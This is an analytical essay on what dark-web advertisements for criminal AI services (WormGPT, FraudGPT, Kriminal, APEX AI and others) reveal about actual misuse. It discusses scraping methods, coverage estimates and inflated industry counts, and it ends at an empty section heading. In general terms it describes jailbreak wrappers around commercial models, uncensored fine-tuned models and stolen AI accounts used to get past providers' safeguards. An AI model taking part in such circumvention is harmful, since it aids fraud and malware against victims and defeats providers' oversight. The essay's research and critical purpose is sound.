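# How much dark market advertising tells us about real AI misuse capability

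## What is advertised as criminal AI, and what an advertisement could show

A criminal AI service is a product based on a language or image model and sold for crime. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text or computer code in response to a written request. The companies behind the leading models train them to refuse requests for malicious software, fraudulent emails and the like, but since 2023 sellers have offered products that supposedly do not refuse. Threat intelligence firms, which watch criminals and sell what they learn to the people defending against them, collect the sellers' advertisements ("listings") and often treat them as evidence of what criminals can do with AI. Listings are appealing as evidence because anyone with access to the right sites can find and count them, while most crimes committed with AI's help stay hidden. But a listing is also a sales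 pitch, usually from an anonymous seller.

### Where sellers advertise, and how firms write it up

Most of the trade takes place on underground forums, which are websites where people discuss cybercrime and do business in it. Some are on the open web, while others can be reached only through an anonymity network such as Tor, which relays traffic through several computers to hide who is visiting which site. A seller opens a thread under a pseudonym, and other members reply with questions, complaints or endorsements. Forums vary in seriousness. Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes HackForums as a sprawling English-language community with a busy marketplace, and Exploit as a far more serious venue.

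Tor markets work more like online shops, with vendor pages and customer reviews, and they mainly deal in other illegal goods. Telegram, a messaging app, lets a seller broadcast to followers through a channel the seller controls. Some sellers avoid all of these and put up a website that Google indexes.

The firms gather this material on a large scale. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* reports more than 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months, drawn from a pool of over 100,000 sources, and the company also has analysts inside closed forums and encrypted chats. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) groups listings from English- and Russian-language forums by advertised capability, such as phishing support or malware generation. *Dark AI* (2026), from the Russian security company BI.ZONE, sorts some 7,400 posts by topic. More than 77% concerned ways around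 the restrictions on public models, 22% concerned uncensored models, and about 1% concerned the use of AI across a whole attack. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (August 2026) reproduces a handful of offers with screenshots, translations and commentary. BI.ZONE and Trellix both end by recommending their own AI products, which is a reason to read their more dramatic commentary with caution.

### Three ways to build a criminal AI service

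Every service needs a backend model, the AI model that actually produces the answers. A seller can get one in three ways.

The expensive way to create a criminal AI model is to train it from scratch. Training means running huge quantities of text through a model until it can produce useful text of its own, and it takes computing power, data and rare expertise. The operator of MessiahGPT, a service on sale in 2026, claims to have done this with leaked documents and material from the dark web. Trellix calls the technical claims unverifiable. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho surveyed the trade at the end of 2025 for the security company TrendAI and found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They think this is because criminals can exploit existing models instead of repeating billions of dollars of research.

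A cheaper way is to run an uncensored model. Several developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, and other people alter them to stop them refusing requests. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, so the method is not clearly separate from training one's own model. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes forum users moving toward these models. They are weaker than the best commercial models, but they behave predictably, and no provider can shut off access.

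The last way is to build a wrapper, a product that passes the user's requests to someone else's model. The seller gives the product criminal branding, but a mainstream company's model answers the questions. The seller usually adds a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model give answers that its maker trained it to refuse. A wrapper is cheap to set up and can be as capable as the model behind it, until the jailbreak stops working or the provider closes the account.

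The firms disagree about which kind is more common. Ciancaglini and Sancho call jailbroken commercial models the dominant approach. BI.ZONE classes about 30% of the uncensored offers it saw as jailbroken commercial models and the other 70% as fine-tuned open models. The figures may differ partly because BI.ZONE included models that people give away.

People also buy and sell access to ordinary AI. ReliaQuest found a seller asking between $140 and $600 for accounts in programmes that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams, and Trellix found a buyer on Exploit offering up to $35 for a stolen login session to Anthropic's Claude. These offers involve no special criminal model, so a collection built around names ending in "GPT" would leave them out.

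### From WormGPT to the services of 2026

The trade in branded services began with WormGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini report in *Hype vs. Reality* that a HackForums member announced it in March 2023 as a work in progress and released it in June. The seller, who went by "Last", asked €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, and promised it would let people do "all sorts of illegal stuff". In July the security firm SlashNext got it to write a fraudulent invoice email and called the results unsettling, and a lot of press coverage followed.

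Krebs traced the account to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said that the service had roughly 200 paying customers, ran on the freely available model GPT-J 6B, and was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT. By then he was already blocking some subjects, including ransomware. The project closed within a day or so of the article. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* reproduces the farewell message, in which "Last" conceded that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

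Imitators had already begun to appear by July 22, 2023, when a seller called CanadianKingpin12 started advertising FraudGPT. Within days the seller added DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that these were new models, since even one would take a team months to develop. For FraudGPT, the best known, they could find only promotional material and demonstration videos. WolfGPT was advertised on July 28 with a single screenshot, XXXGPT on July 29 in one post that drew no replies from users, and Evil-GPT on August 9 for $10. On August 3 CanadianKingpin12 began deleting every trace of the seller's four products. Outpost24 notes that some customers in the WormGPT and FraudGPT period had apparently bought yearly or lifetime licences, and that none of the tools stayed up for more than a month and a half.

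The names have lasted much longer. In February 2025 an account on BreachForums offered a new "WormGPT". The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that it appeared to be a wrapper on xAI's model Grok. DIG AI, a dark web assistant that the firm Resecurity identified in September 2025, was still in the news in October 2026, when Underhill (2026) covered it in *DIG AI*. Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, supposedly runs on its operator's own machines. The selection below also includes two more 2026 reports, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* and Markovic's (2026) *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*.

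| Service | Where sellers advertise it | Asking price | What they promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX AI | DarkForums; a probable successor on Exploit | $100 a month on Exploit | A complete attack plan from one domain name | Trellix |
| MessiahGPT | BreachForums, Telegram | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | A model trained with no ethical limits | Trellix |
| DarkGPT | Russian-language Telegram channels | 3 free queries, then paid access | Malicious code without restrictions | Trellix |
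| WormGPT (a copy) | Underground forum | $15 or $50 a month | A malicious AI assistant | ReliaQuest |
| Kriminal | Open web, a cybercrime network | Free to $99 a month | Answers to everything | ThreatDown |
| Luciferus | Hacking forum | Subscription | Uncensored answers | Markovic |

### The parts of a listing

Kriminal is a good specimen because its sales page has nearly everything a listing can have.

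Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* draws two lessons for sellers from the early services, that wrapping a model is cheap and that a slick name sells. But a name doesn't identify a product, since at least three or four unrelated ones have by now been called "WormGPT".

Kriminal has five price tiers, from free to $99 a month. These are asking prices, so they don't show what anyone paid. But the cheapest paid plan is $12.99, which suggests that Kriminal's operators are not aiming at ransomware gangs with paid staff.

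Kriminal's sellers advertise dossiers on people for $0.55 to $0.90 each, tracing of cryptocurrency payments, a mode for writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and, in the top tier, four "agents" with names like PHANTOM and WRAITH. On a cybercrime network, they also say that Kriminal is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown read the website's code and found Grok listed there as the main engine.

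Many sellers post screenshots, but Kriminal has a status dashboard and a version log, which make it look like an active business. Other sellers show sample output. The sample for APEX AI describes a target company with exposed passwords for its cloud servers and a newly appointed security chief who would be a good recipient for a fake email. The sample is specific and quite persuasive, but the seller chose it, and a screenshot can't rule out a lucky run or an answer typed by hand.

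Kriminal gives buyers a login button and a cryptocurrency checkout as its means of contact, while forum sellers more often give a Telegram handle. Within a month of WormGPT's launch, rival Telegram channels were offering it, and "Last" was warning that anyone selling it outside two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. Outpost24 suspects that one of the rivals was WormGPT's own developer. An analyst who records the text of a listing but leaves out the contact details can easily mistake two products for one or count one product twice.

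Finally, sellers advertise their number of users. Kriminal's page lists more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) rightly treats both figures as claims, but even if true, they amount to only about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan includes about 200 messages a month, so 92 subscribers who used up one month's allowance would account for the whole total. Either the typical "user" typed a few questions and left, or the operators made the numbers up. FraudGPT's seller already claimed more than 3,000 successful users in the first posts, in July 2023. The same seller elsewhere claimed over 3,000 confirmed sales of all kinds of illicit goods since 2019, so the figure may have been carried over from the older business.

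### Six claims

People cite listings in support of at least six different claims. In rough order of how hard they are to establish, they are:

1. **Someone is offering a tool.** The listing is enough to show this, once the analyst has ruled out copies and impostors.
2. **Buyers receive something.** This takes a test purchase or believable accounts from customers. Sellers who take the money and vanish are common enough that forum members have a word for them, "rippers".
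3. **The tool does what the listing says.** Somebody has to run it on the advertised tasks and check the output. SlashNext's email was evidence about WormGPT and fraud emails; it had no bearing on the seller's promise of malware that antivirus programs would miss.
4. **The tool does more than free or legal tools.** The question here is uplift: how much better a person does with the tool than with the best alternative already available. Answering it requires a comparison, and for WormGPT the maker personally conceded the point.
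5. **Criminals use it.** Paying customers are not proof, because researchers, journalists and the merely curious also pay. Better evidence would be traces of the tool in a real attack, seized chat logs or an AI provider's account records.
6. **The use causes harm.** Here an investigator must connect the tool to a victim's loss and give some reason to think that the loss would otherwise have been smaller or would not have happened.

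The claims are ordered by how hard it is to find evidence for them, and a later claim can be true without all the earlier ones. Criminals may well use a tool that is no better than a free one (5 without 4), perhaps because they don't know about the free one. A tool that falls short of its listing may still do damage. BI.ZONE found that none of the popular uncensored models it tested could produce a ready-to-use tool, yet judged that they could speed up routine work for experienced attackers. Serious harm from AI can also occur without any listing. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes free tools and stolen access to legitimate services as often the default at the cheap end of the market, so refuting every seller's boast would not show that criminals lack capable AI.

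A careless writer can make all six claims in one sentence, as in this invented example: "Criminals are using AI tools such as APEX AI, on sale for $100 a month, to launch attacks that once required a skilled team, at mounting cost to businesses." A screenshot of the listing supports only "on sale for $100 a month", which is claim 1. "To launch attacks" implies that buyers get a working product (claims 2 and 3), and "that once required a skilled team" implies an advantage over what was already available (claim 4). "Are using" states claim 5, and "at mounting cost" states claim 6. Having a source for the price makes the other claims look sourced too.

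Real cases usually involve several authors. Trellix wrote that outsiders could not verify whether APEX AI consistently delivers, and described no test of the service. It did have some evidence beyond the listing, namely interested replies within 24 hours and an exploit program that a possibly related seller attributed to the tool. For another product in the same collection, a program for disguising malware, it had a public review and a support dispute, which are decent evidence for claim 2. Its conclusion still describes all the services together as "in active use", which is claim 5. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, called APEX AI "a tool that provides nation-state-level attack planning capabilities", which states the seller's promise as fact (claim 3). KnowBe4, a security training company, told readers in *Warning* (2026) that the tools "dramatically lower the barrier for unskilled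 crooks", which is claim 4 and close to claim 5. The seller of APEX AI's probable successor is more modest, telling customers in the Russian-language listing that they are buying "a tool, not a wizard" and that serious work takes skill with AI.

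## Collecting advertisements: what a scrape reaches and what it misses

To collect thousands of listings, researchers write a crawler, which follows links through a site and opens one page after another, and a scraper, which copies the useful parts of each page (title, author, date, price, text) into a database. "Scrape" can mean the whole process or the collection it produces. Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research*, reviewed 99 academic articles on cybercrime communities and concluded that the work is often more art than science. About three-quarters of the articles included no check against an outside source. A firm's count of AI-related posts, such as Flashpoint's 2.6 million, depends on which sites the crawler visited, how often it returned, and what it could not open.

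### Choosing the sites

Nobody keeps a register of underground sites, so researchers start from the ones they know. Of the 99 articles, 96% dealt with English-language forums, and few covered Russian, Spanish or Arabic ones. Hughes and colleagues also found that researchers keep returning to forums that others have already studied, while many new ones go unexamined. An English-only collection of criminal AI advertisements would miss the listings for DarkGPT, whose sellers work through Russian-language Telegram channels, and for the probable successor to APEX AI, which is on sale in Russian on Exploit.

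One way to find more sites is to follow mentions. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, did this within Dread, a Tor discussion forum built like Reddit. They began with its main fraud community, identified the 20 other communities that members mentioned most often there, and kept eight. They dropped general discussion areas, communities with fewer than 100 posts, and the official channels of particular markets. These exclusions suited their study of how fraudsters share knowledge, but someone collecting listings would want to include the market channels. Following mentions also misses any group whose members keep quiet about it.

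Chat apps make it harder to choose which communities to scrape. In October 2016 HackForums closed the section where members sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The trade scattered across many group chats on Telegram and Discord. Hughes and colleagues point out that researchers can no longer be certain they have found all the popular communities and must keep checking which ones are still active.

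### Getting access

*A tight scrape* (Turk, Pastrana and Collier, 2020) describes crawling 26 forums, 20 of them in English, and about 300 chat channels. Sixteen of the forums required an account. Nine reserved some content for members who had paid or built up a reputation. One closed Russian forum charged $100 for entry but admitted people free if they could demonstrate extensive hacking experience.

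Academics have mostly studied open forums. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains CrimeBB, the largest dataset of its kind, and shares it with other academics. In *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil note that as of 2025 it contained only open forums. They spent five years crawling a closed forum through a single account from an anonymous industry partner, and collected 1.3 million posts, 72.4% of them in Russian and 14.4% in English.

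Even from inside the forum, the team could not read everything. One section is open only to members whom other members have vouched and voted for. Elsewhere on the forum, some posts are hidden from anyone who has not posted enough. These hidden posts make up only about 0.5% of the dataset, but the team could not measure the section that requires a vote. Their ethics protocol ruled out interacting with the forum, so they could not gain access to either.

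A scrape also misses private messages. Buyers often answer a listing privately, so haggling, demonstrations and some complaints appear only in leaked or seized databases.

It is hard to say how much this distorts the picture of AI tools. Mischinger and colleagues argue that requiring a fee or an invitation filters out the curious, and that serious criminals gather in closed places. If so, open forums will over-represent products for beginners.

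### Crawling, bans and vanished posts

Forum administrators look for crawlers and ban them. Turk and colleagues lost accounts on three of their 26 forums, and on the largest one the bans came most often while the crawler was reading posts five or six years old, which almost nobody else opens. They had to slow down to about one page a minute for old material. Old posts are therefore the slowest to collect, which makes it harder to compare this year's listings with those of 2023. A slow crawl also misses posts that appear while it is running. By the time Mischinger and colleagues had finished their first pass through the closed forum, a substantial number of new posts had appeared and they had to make another pass.

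Many crawlers save only text, which researchers prefer because images and attachments can include illegal pictures or malware. But Turk and colleagues saw sellers post advertisements as picture banners, and a text search for "WormGPT" won't find the name inside a banner. A text-only crawl also misses screenshots and demonstration videos, which are often the only evidence a seller offers. On the closed forum, 40,341 posts (about 3%) included an image.

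In chat channels, the obstacle is usually a human moderator who notices that a member never speaks. Of the two main apps, Telegram gives developers an interface that makes collection simple, while Discord has no equivalent and its redesigns keep breaking scrapers. That difference alone will probably make Telegram overrepresented in a collection of chat listings. Because several conversations run through a channel at once, it is also hard to tell which replies belong to which offer.

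A scrape can also miss advertisements that sellers delete. FraudGPT's seller began deleting every trace of it twelve days after first advertising it. A crawler that visited once a month would have had roughly a 40% chance of arriving in that time. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between crawls that fetch only new posts and crawls that copy the whole site each time. The first kind is quicker but can miss edits to old posts, such as a price cut or a removed promise.

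Whole sites vanish when police seize them or the owners run off with the money. *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* contains copies that its compiler began saving after concluding that no market or forum could be counted on to last. Later researchers depend on such copies. When HackForums removed its denial-of-service section, the CrimeBB team could recover part of it only because another group had scraped it earlier.

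### Removing duplicates and linking accounts

A raw scrape contains the same offer many times. Suppose a seller posts one AI tool on four forums, two resellers copy the text, and an impostor who intends to deliver nothing copies it too. That makes seven listings, four sellers and one product. All three counts are correct, but they measure different things, and a report that gives "seven tools" has mistaken listings for products.

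Software can merge listings with identical text, but here that would reduce the seven listings to one and hide the impostor's. The software would also miss a copy that a reseller had translated or renamed. Contact details help to tell these cases apart, as they did with the rival WormGPT channels on Telegram, but not when a seller uses several handles. Some judgement by a person who has read the listings seems unavoidable.

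Linking accounts to sellers is similar. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) found about 8,300 HackForums usernames that also existed on a game-hacking forum, and 1,300 that existed on another hacking forum. Some of these matches are coincidences. Others are the same person, since criminals like to carry a reputation from one site to the next. An impostor would choose a known name to benefit from that reputation.

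A PGP key is a better link, because a seller can use this cryptographic key to prove that two accounts have the same owner. But sellers change keys too. Dutch police took over Hansa, a large Tor drug market, in June 2017, and many of its sellers moved to a competitor called Dream Market. According to NL Times, 20% of the drug dealers who moved changed the name of their shop and 14% changed their key. Analysts who miss such changes will count one seller as two. If they trust names too readily, they will make the opposite mistake and may credit a fraudster with somebody else's record.

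### How much a scrape misses

Two studies with hard numbers on coverage appear to disagree wildly.

Pastrana and colleagues built CrimeBB from 48 million posts on four forums, about four-fifths of them from HackForums. HackForums displays post counts for each section, and the team used these to check that they had captured between 96.1% and 99.8% of its posts, depending on the category, and 98.9% in the marketplace. CrimeBB has since grown to 34 forums, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses more than 100 million of its forum posts and chat discussions to study criminals' use of AI.

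*Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) checked scrapes of the Hansa market against a stricter standard, the market's internal database, which the police held. It found that even a decent scraping routine might miss about 46% of what was on the market. The missed listings differed significantly from the captured ones in price, views and product category. Revenue projections from the scrapes came to only a quarter of Hansa's true $50 million. Losing 46% evenly would have cut the total by only about half, so much of the shortfall probably came from the unevenness of the loss and from treating each buyer review as one sale.

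The team also simulated other ways of scraping. A single scrape would capture 14% on average, and two would capture 30%. Frequent visits helped most, even at irregular intervals.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The HackForums comparison shows that a careful crawler copies nearly everything on display, but it can't show what moderators and sellers had removed before the crawl began in May 2017. The Hansa comparison includes material that the scrapers could never access or that was gone before their next visit.

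Hansa's percentages do not carry over directly to AI listings, because Hansa was a drug market and forum threads tend to stay up longer than market offers. But for a report based on one or two visits to a market, 14% to 30% is a better starting assumption than 96%. Tests of this quality are likely to remain rare, since they need a seized database and police cooperation. According to the study's *Artifact Appendix*, the researchers did all their work on the Hansa data at Dutch law enforcement offices and never held a copy.

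### Estimating the listings nobody saw

Researchers can estimate how much they missed even without a seized database. Cuevas and colleagues recommend abundance estimators, which are methods for estimating the size of a population from incomplete samples. The simplest is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If many fish in the second catch are marked, the lake can't hold many more fish than they have caught.

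For listings, let N be the unknown total, n1 the number in the first scrape, n2 the number in the second, and m the number that appear in both. The first scrape "marks" a share n1 / N of all listings. If the second scrape is a fair sample, the same share of it should carry marks, so m / n2 = n1 / N. Rearranging gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

If one scrape finds 60 listings, another finds 50, and 20 are in both, the estimated total is N = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the scrapes contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different listings, so both missed about 60.

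The formula relies on matching listings correctly. If sellers have reworded five of the 20 shared listings and the analyst fails to recognise them, m falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. Turnover between the scrapes can also shrink the overlap, as old listings vanish and new ones arrive, and push the estimate above the number on the site on either day.

The more serious trouble is that listings are not equally easy to find. Some sellers repost constantly, pay for banners and keep their threads at the top of the page. Others post once. Heavily promoted listings are likelier to turn up in both scrapes, which makes m too large, and since m is at the bottom of the fraction, N comes out too small. The same invented scrapes could have come from this population:

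| Listings | Really exist | First scrape | Second scrape | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Posted once | 300 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| All | 325 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The analyst sees only the totals in the bottom row, which still give an estimate of 150, while the true number is 325. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers (20 × 20 / 16 = 25 and 40 × 30 / 4 = 300), but this works only if the analyst can tell the groups apart. If the matching is sound and turnover is low, it is safest to read the simple estimate as a minimum. The estimate does not include listings in a section that neither scrape could enter.

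The table also shows that the collection overrepresents promoted listings. The two scrapes caught 24 of the 25 promoted listings and 66 of the 300 others, so promoted listings make up 27% of the collection but less than 8% of all listings.

### Loud sellers and silent users

This over-representation of the sellers who advertise most inflates apparent capability. Those sellers do not necessarily have the best products, and Hughes and colleagues warn that vendors have good reason to exaggerate in a market where reputation matters. A few people can also write much of a site's text. On Dread, 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments that Sundriyal and colleagues collected. Not all of those users were sellers, but a few sellers can account for many listings in the same way. One seller, CanadianKingpin12, supplied four of the branded AI products of summer 2023.

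Meanwhile, people with a method that works have reasons to keep it to themselves, which creates an opposite bias that hides capability. A jailbreak lasts longer if the AI company doesn't hear of it, competitors can copy a good fraud technique, and the police can read public posts. Hughes and colleagues describe an older example. Forum members used to discuss how to configure Zeus, a program that steals banking details, but skilled criminals who were careful about their own security probably stayed out of those discussions. Researchers mostly saw newcomers asking questions.

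This argument has limits. Some people with a working product make their living by selling it, and they need customers to find them. We also can't tell from silence whether people are hiding something or have nothing to hide. Sundriyal and colleagues found that eight of some 17,700 posts and comments mentioned AI in the Dread communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money. They could not tell whether AI is of little use for such work, whether it has yet to catch on, or whether the people doing the work don't discuss it in semi-public forums.

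Exaggerated advertisements distort the average claim in a collection, and people who misuse AI without advertising are missing from it. Neither effect can be measured from a scrape, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Scraping the same sites more thoroughly does not help much either. In the invented example, enough visits would eventually find all 325 listings, and promoted ones would no longer be overrepresented in the file. But a seller who advertises one product under four names would still account for four entries, and the descriptions would still be sales copy. More visits would also never find a fraudster who uses AI every day but has never advertised it.

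## Counting posts and reading what users say

Once posts are in a database, the easiest way to analyze them is to count them, and most of the figures about criminal AI in the press are counts of posts containing certain words. Reading the posts takes far longer. The few teams that have done it found a lot of talk about AI but little sign that it was helping anyone, except with spam, routine coding and some kinds of fraud.

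### Where the industry's numbers come from

Mentions of malicious AI tools on cybercrime forums rose by 200% in 2024, according to KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025). KELA, a threat intelligence firm, counted 1,632 mentions in 2023 and 5,214 in 2024, so the exact rise was 219%. The search terms were product names, which Kishon (2025), in *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024*, lists as WormGPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT and FraudGPT "and others".

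But these products hardly existed in the first half of 2023. KELA says sellers began promoting WormGPT and FraudGPT that July, so the comparison sets about half a year against a whole one. If all the 2023 mentions came between July and December, the monthly average rose from 272 to about 435, or by 60%. Some of that rise may also come from how KELA collected and counted posts. KELA gives no total for the posts it collected in each year, and a firm that added new forums or channels in 2024 would find more mentions even if nobody was talking more about these products. KELA also doesn't explain whether it counted a reposted advertisement once or every time.

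A mention can also be a complaint. KELA describes how the ransomware group Kill Security mocked a WormGPT seller, leaked the product's prompt for free and warned others not to pay $200 for it. A search for "WormGPT" would return that warning along with the advertisements. One name may cover several products, as with WormGPT. KELA lists DarkGPT among the tools similar to WormGPT, but also describes a DarkGPT that searches stolen login records.

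Later reports make KELA's number sound more impressive. HEAL Security's *List of AI Tools Promoted by Threat Actors in Underground Forums* (2025) repeats it and adds that the surge represents "not just increased chatter, but a fundamental shift" in how criminals operate, although KELA counted only chatter. Underhill also reports a rise of "over 200%", but from 2024 to 2025 and in "mentions and use". That may be KELA's figure with the years changed, and KELA did not measure use.

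KELA's count of talk about jailbreaks rose less, by 52%, from 2,747 to 4,167. For this count, KELA searched for "jailbreak" together with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Even this comparison is a little uneven, because Google's chatbot was called Bard until February 2024.

Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* (2026) reports a much steeper rise. Its author, an analyst of underground markets, writes of counting 38 dark web forum posts about AI hacking tools in December 2025 and nearly 1,500 in February 2026. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, had already given the same numbers in a speech on June 2, 2026. Thrive's list of sources includes Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026), which covers the speech, so the numbers almost certainly come from the same count.

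Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, gives the exact figures, 38 and 1,486, and says that Halcyon analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets. It is less clear what the posts were. Muncaster describes them as posts mentioning AI, Computer Weekly as posts about AI, and CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) as "AI utility posts". Thrive calls them all forum posts, though 77 of the 102 places Halcyon searched were Telegram channels.

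Halcyon's December figure is suspiciously low. Kaiser reportedly said that dark web forums had virtually no mention of AI hacking tools before 2026, but KELA had found more than 5,000 mentions in 2024. Flashpoint counted over six million AI-related mentions in December 2025, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. That is about 158,000 times Halcyon's figure. The two firms must have searched for very different things in very different places.

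Even a small absolute increase is a large percentage increase from a base of 38. The 1,486 posts were spread over 102 places, which averages about 15 each for the month, or one every other day. A few new channels with automated advertising could account for the increase. Muncaster reports that jailbroken and stolen AI services made up most of the offers, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents, and CSO Online adds that some WormGPT sellers collect payments and provide nothing. None of these articles splits the 1,486 posts by type, so hacking tools may be a small part of the increase.

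Flashpoint's totals are so large that they raise the opposite worry, that repeated advertisements inflate the count. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, or about 120,000 a day. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) mentions "high-density spamming" in the channels where sellers offer such tools. If the total includes every copy of a spammed advertisement, it mostly measures the volume of automated posting.

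None of these published figures separates discussion of criminals' own activity from discussion of the news, and the news share could be large. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes and colleagues found that most forum discussion of using cloned voices and faked video to deceive people was about articles in the security press. If a firm publishes an alarming count and forum members discuss the coverage, that discussion could raise the next count.

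### Reading 3,203 threads

Hughes and colleagues also counted threads, and they read several thousand of them. They worked on a small part of the CrimeBB collection. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, describes the study as an analysis of a dataset of 100 million posts, but that is the size of the whole collection.

The team started with a keyword search. The list included obvious terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" and "AI" in capitals, and the everyday words "model" and "prompt". A match in a single post brought in the whole thread, and a match in the name of a forum's subsection brought in every thread in that subsection. The search returned 808,526 threads. The team then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895.

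88% of the matches were in threads older than ChatGPT. Some of those threads were about earlier kinds of AI, but many can't have been about AI at all. Such a search has low precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) but high recall (the share of relevant items that get flagged). KELA's list of product names has high precision but low recall. Nearly every post containing "FraudGPT" is related to criminal AI, but the list misses people who commit fraud with ordinary ChatGPT.

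The team sorted the threads with a topic model, software that groups texts by similarity. It produced 122 topics, and the team judged 11 of them to be about AI. One of the AI topics that grew sharply in 2025 was AI's effect on employment, as forum members with day jobs in programming worried about losing them. A firm counting AI-related posts would include these worries in its total. The grouping was rough, though. When the team checked six subsections devoted to AI, it found that the model had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads.

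The team put together three samples for close reading: 300 threads drawn at random and balanced across forums and dates, another 300 balanced across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

They found plenty of interest in criminal AI services but no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded in using them to learn to hack or build working tools. Until late 2024, developers advertised new services on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted chats to show that a service would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers said the services were not particularly useful, and some reported that the code did not work without a lot of expert help.

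Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of these services declined from early 2024, and that WormGPT never came up in more than 25 threads at a time. Yet KELA's count of mentions more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Both results may be right, since KELA also watches Telegram and counts mentions, while Hughes and colleagues count threads. An advertisement reposted 50 times in one thread could add 50 to KELA's count and one to the thread count. I would trust the thread count more as a guide to interest, but it leaves out whatever moved to chat apps.

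Members had more to say about mainstream models. Early on, many succeeded with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working ones were hard to find and lasted only a few days or a week. People who could already program found that chatbots did save them time, mostly in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Beginners got stuck because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find new software flaws or to make malware harder to detect.

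The gains came in businesses that already relied on volume. Members generated blogs in bulk to earn advertising money, sold AI-written e-books, and made social media bots look less like bots. Romance scammers used AI for messages, pictures and voices, and one described answering victims with a voice cloned in real time. But the blogs and e-books needed a lot of manual editing, and typical schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

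Hughes and colleagues suggest a more modest use for listings, which is to track the price of fake nude images of real people over time. In 2023 a seller was asking $1 for one. People pay for this service only while mainstream image generators refuse to provide it, so a falling price could mean that the safeguards are getting easier to avoid, though competition between sellers would also push it down.

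### What "97.3% other" means

The language model that flagged threads for the third sample put 95,292 of the 97,895 threads, or 97.3%, in a category called "other". This result is much too narrow to prove that 97.3% of criminals' talk about AI has nothing to do with using it.

The researchers had asked the model about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it, and about hacking in the same style. Threads on these subjects had four possible labels: using vibe coding, discussing it, changing one's practice because of it, and overcoming a barrier with it. Everything else was labelled "other", including a thread about filling 500 websites with AI-written text and one that matched the word "model" but had nothing to do with AI. The random samples contained kinds of AI use that did not appear in the flagged threads and that the team said were far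 more common.

The flags were not very accurate either. The researchers read the 2,603 flagged threads and judged roughly 80% of them relevant, which they call a rough impression. The finer labels were wrong almost every time. The model marked only 106 threads, about 0.1%, as describing a barrier that AI had helped someone overcome, and the team rightly refused to analyse that figure because it was unreliable.

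A precision of 80% gives 2,603 × 0.8, or about 2,080 relevant threads. It reveals nothing about recall, which depends on how many relevant threads the model put in "other". Because that category is so big, even a low error rate there matters a great deal:

| Share of "other" threads that were really relevant | Relevant threads missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 480 | 81% |
| 1% | about 950 | 69% |
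| 2% | about 1,910 | 52% |
| 5% | about 4,760 | 30% |

At a 5% error rate, the model would have missed more than twice as many relevant threads as it found. The true rate is unknown. The team checked the labels on a trial batch of 100 threads and found them acceptable, but that is too few to establish the rate. Suppose 97 of the 100 were "other" and the model made no mistakes among them. A true error rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, and 3% of 95,292 is about 2,860 missed threads.

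The 300 randomly chosen threads could have narrowed this down. If the rate were 5%, about 15 of them should have been relevant threads that the model had labelled "other", and the two readers would have had a good chance of spotting them. Hughes and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but they warn that the flagged threads alone would give a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum members do.

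### The first half of 2026

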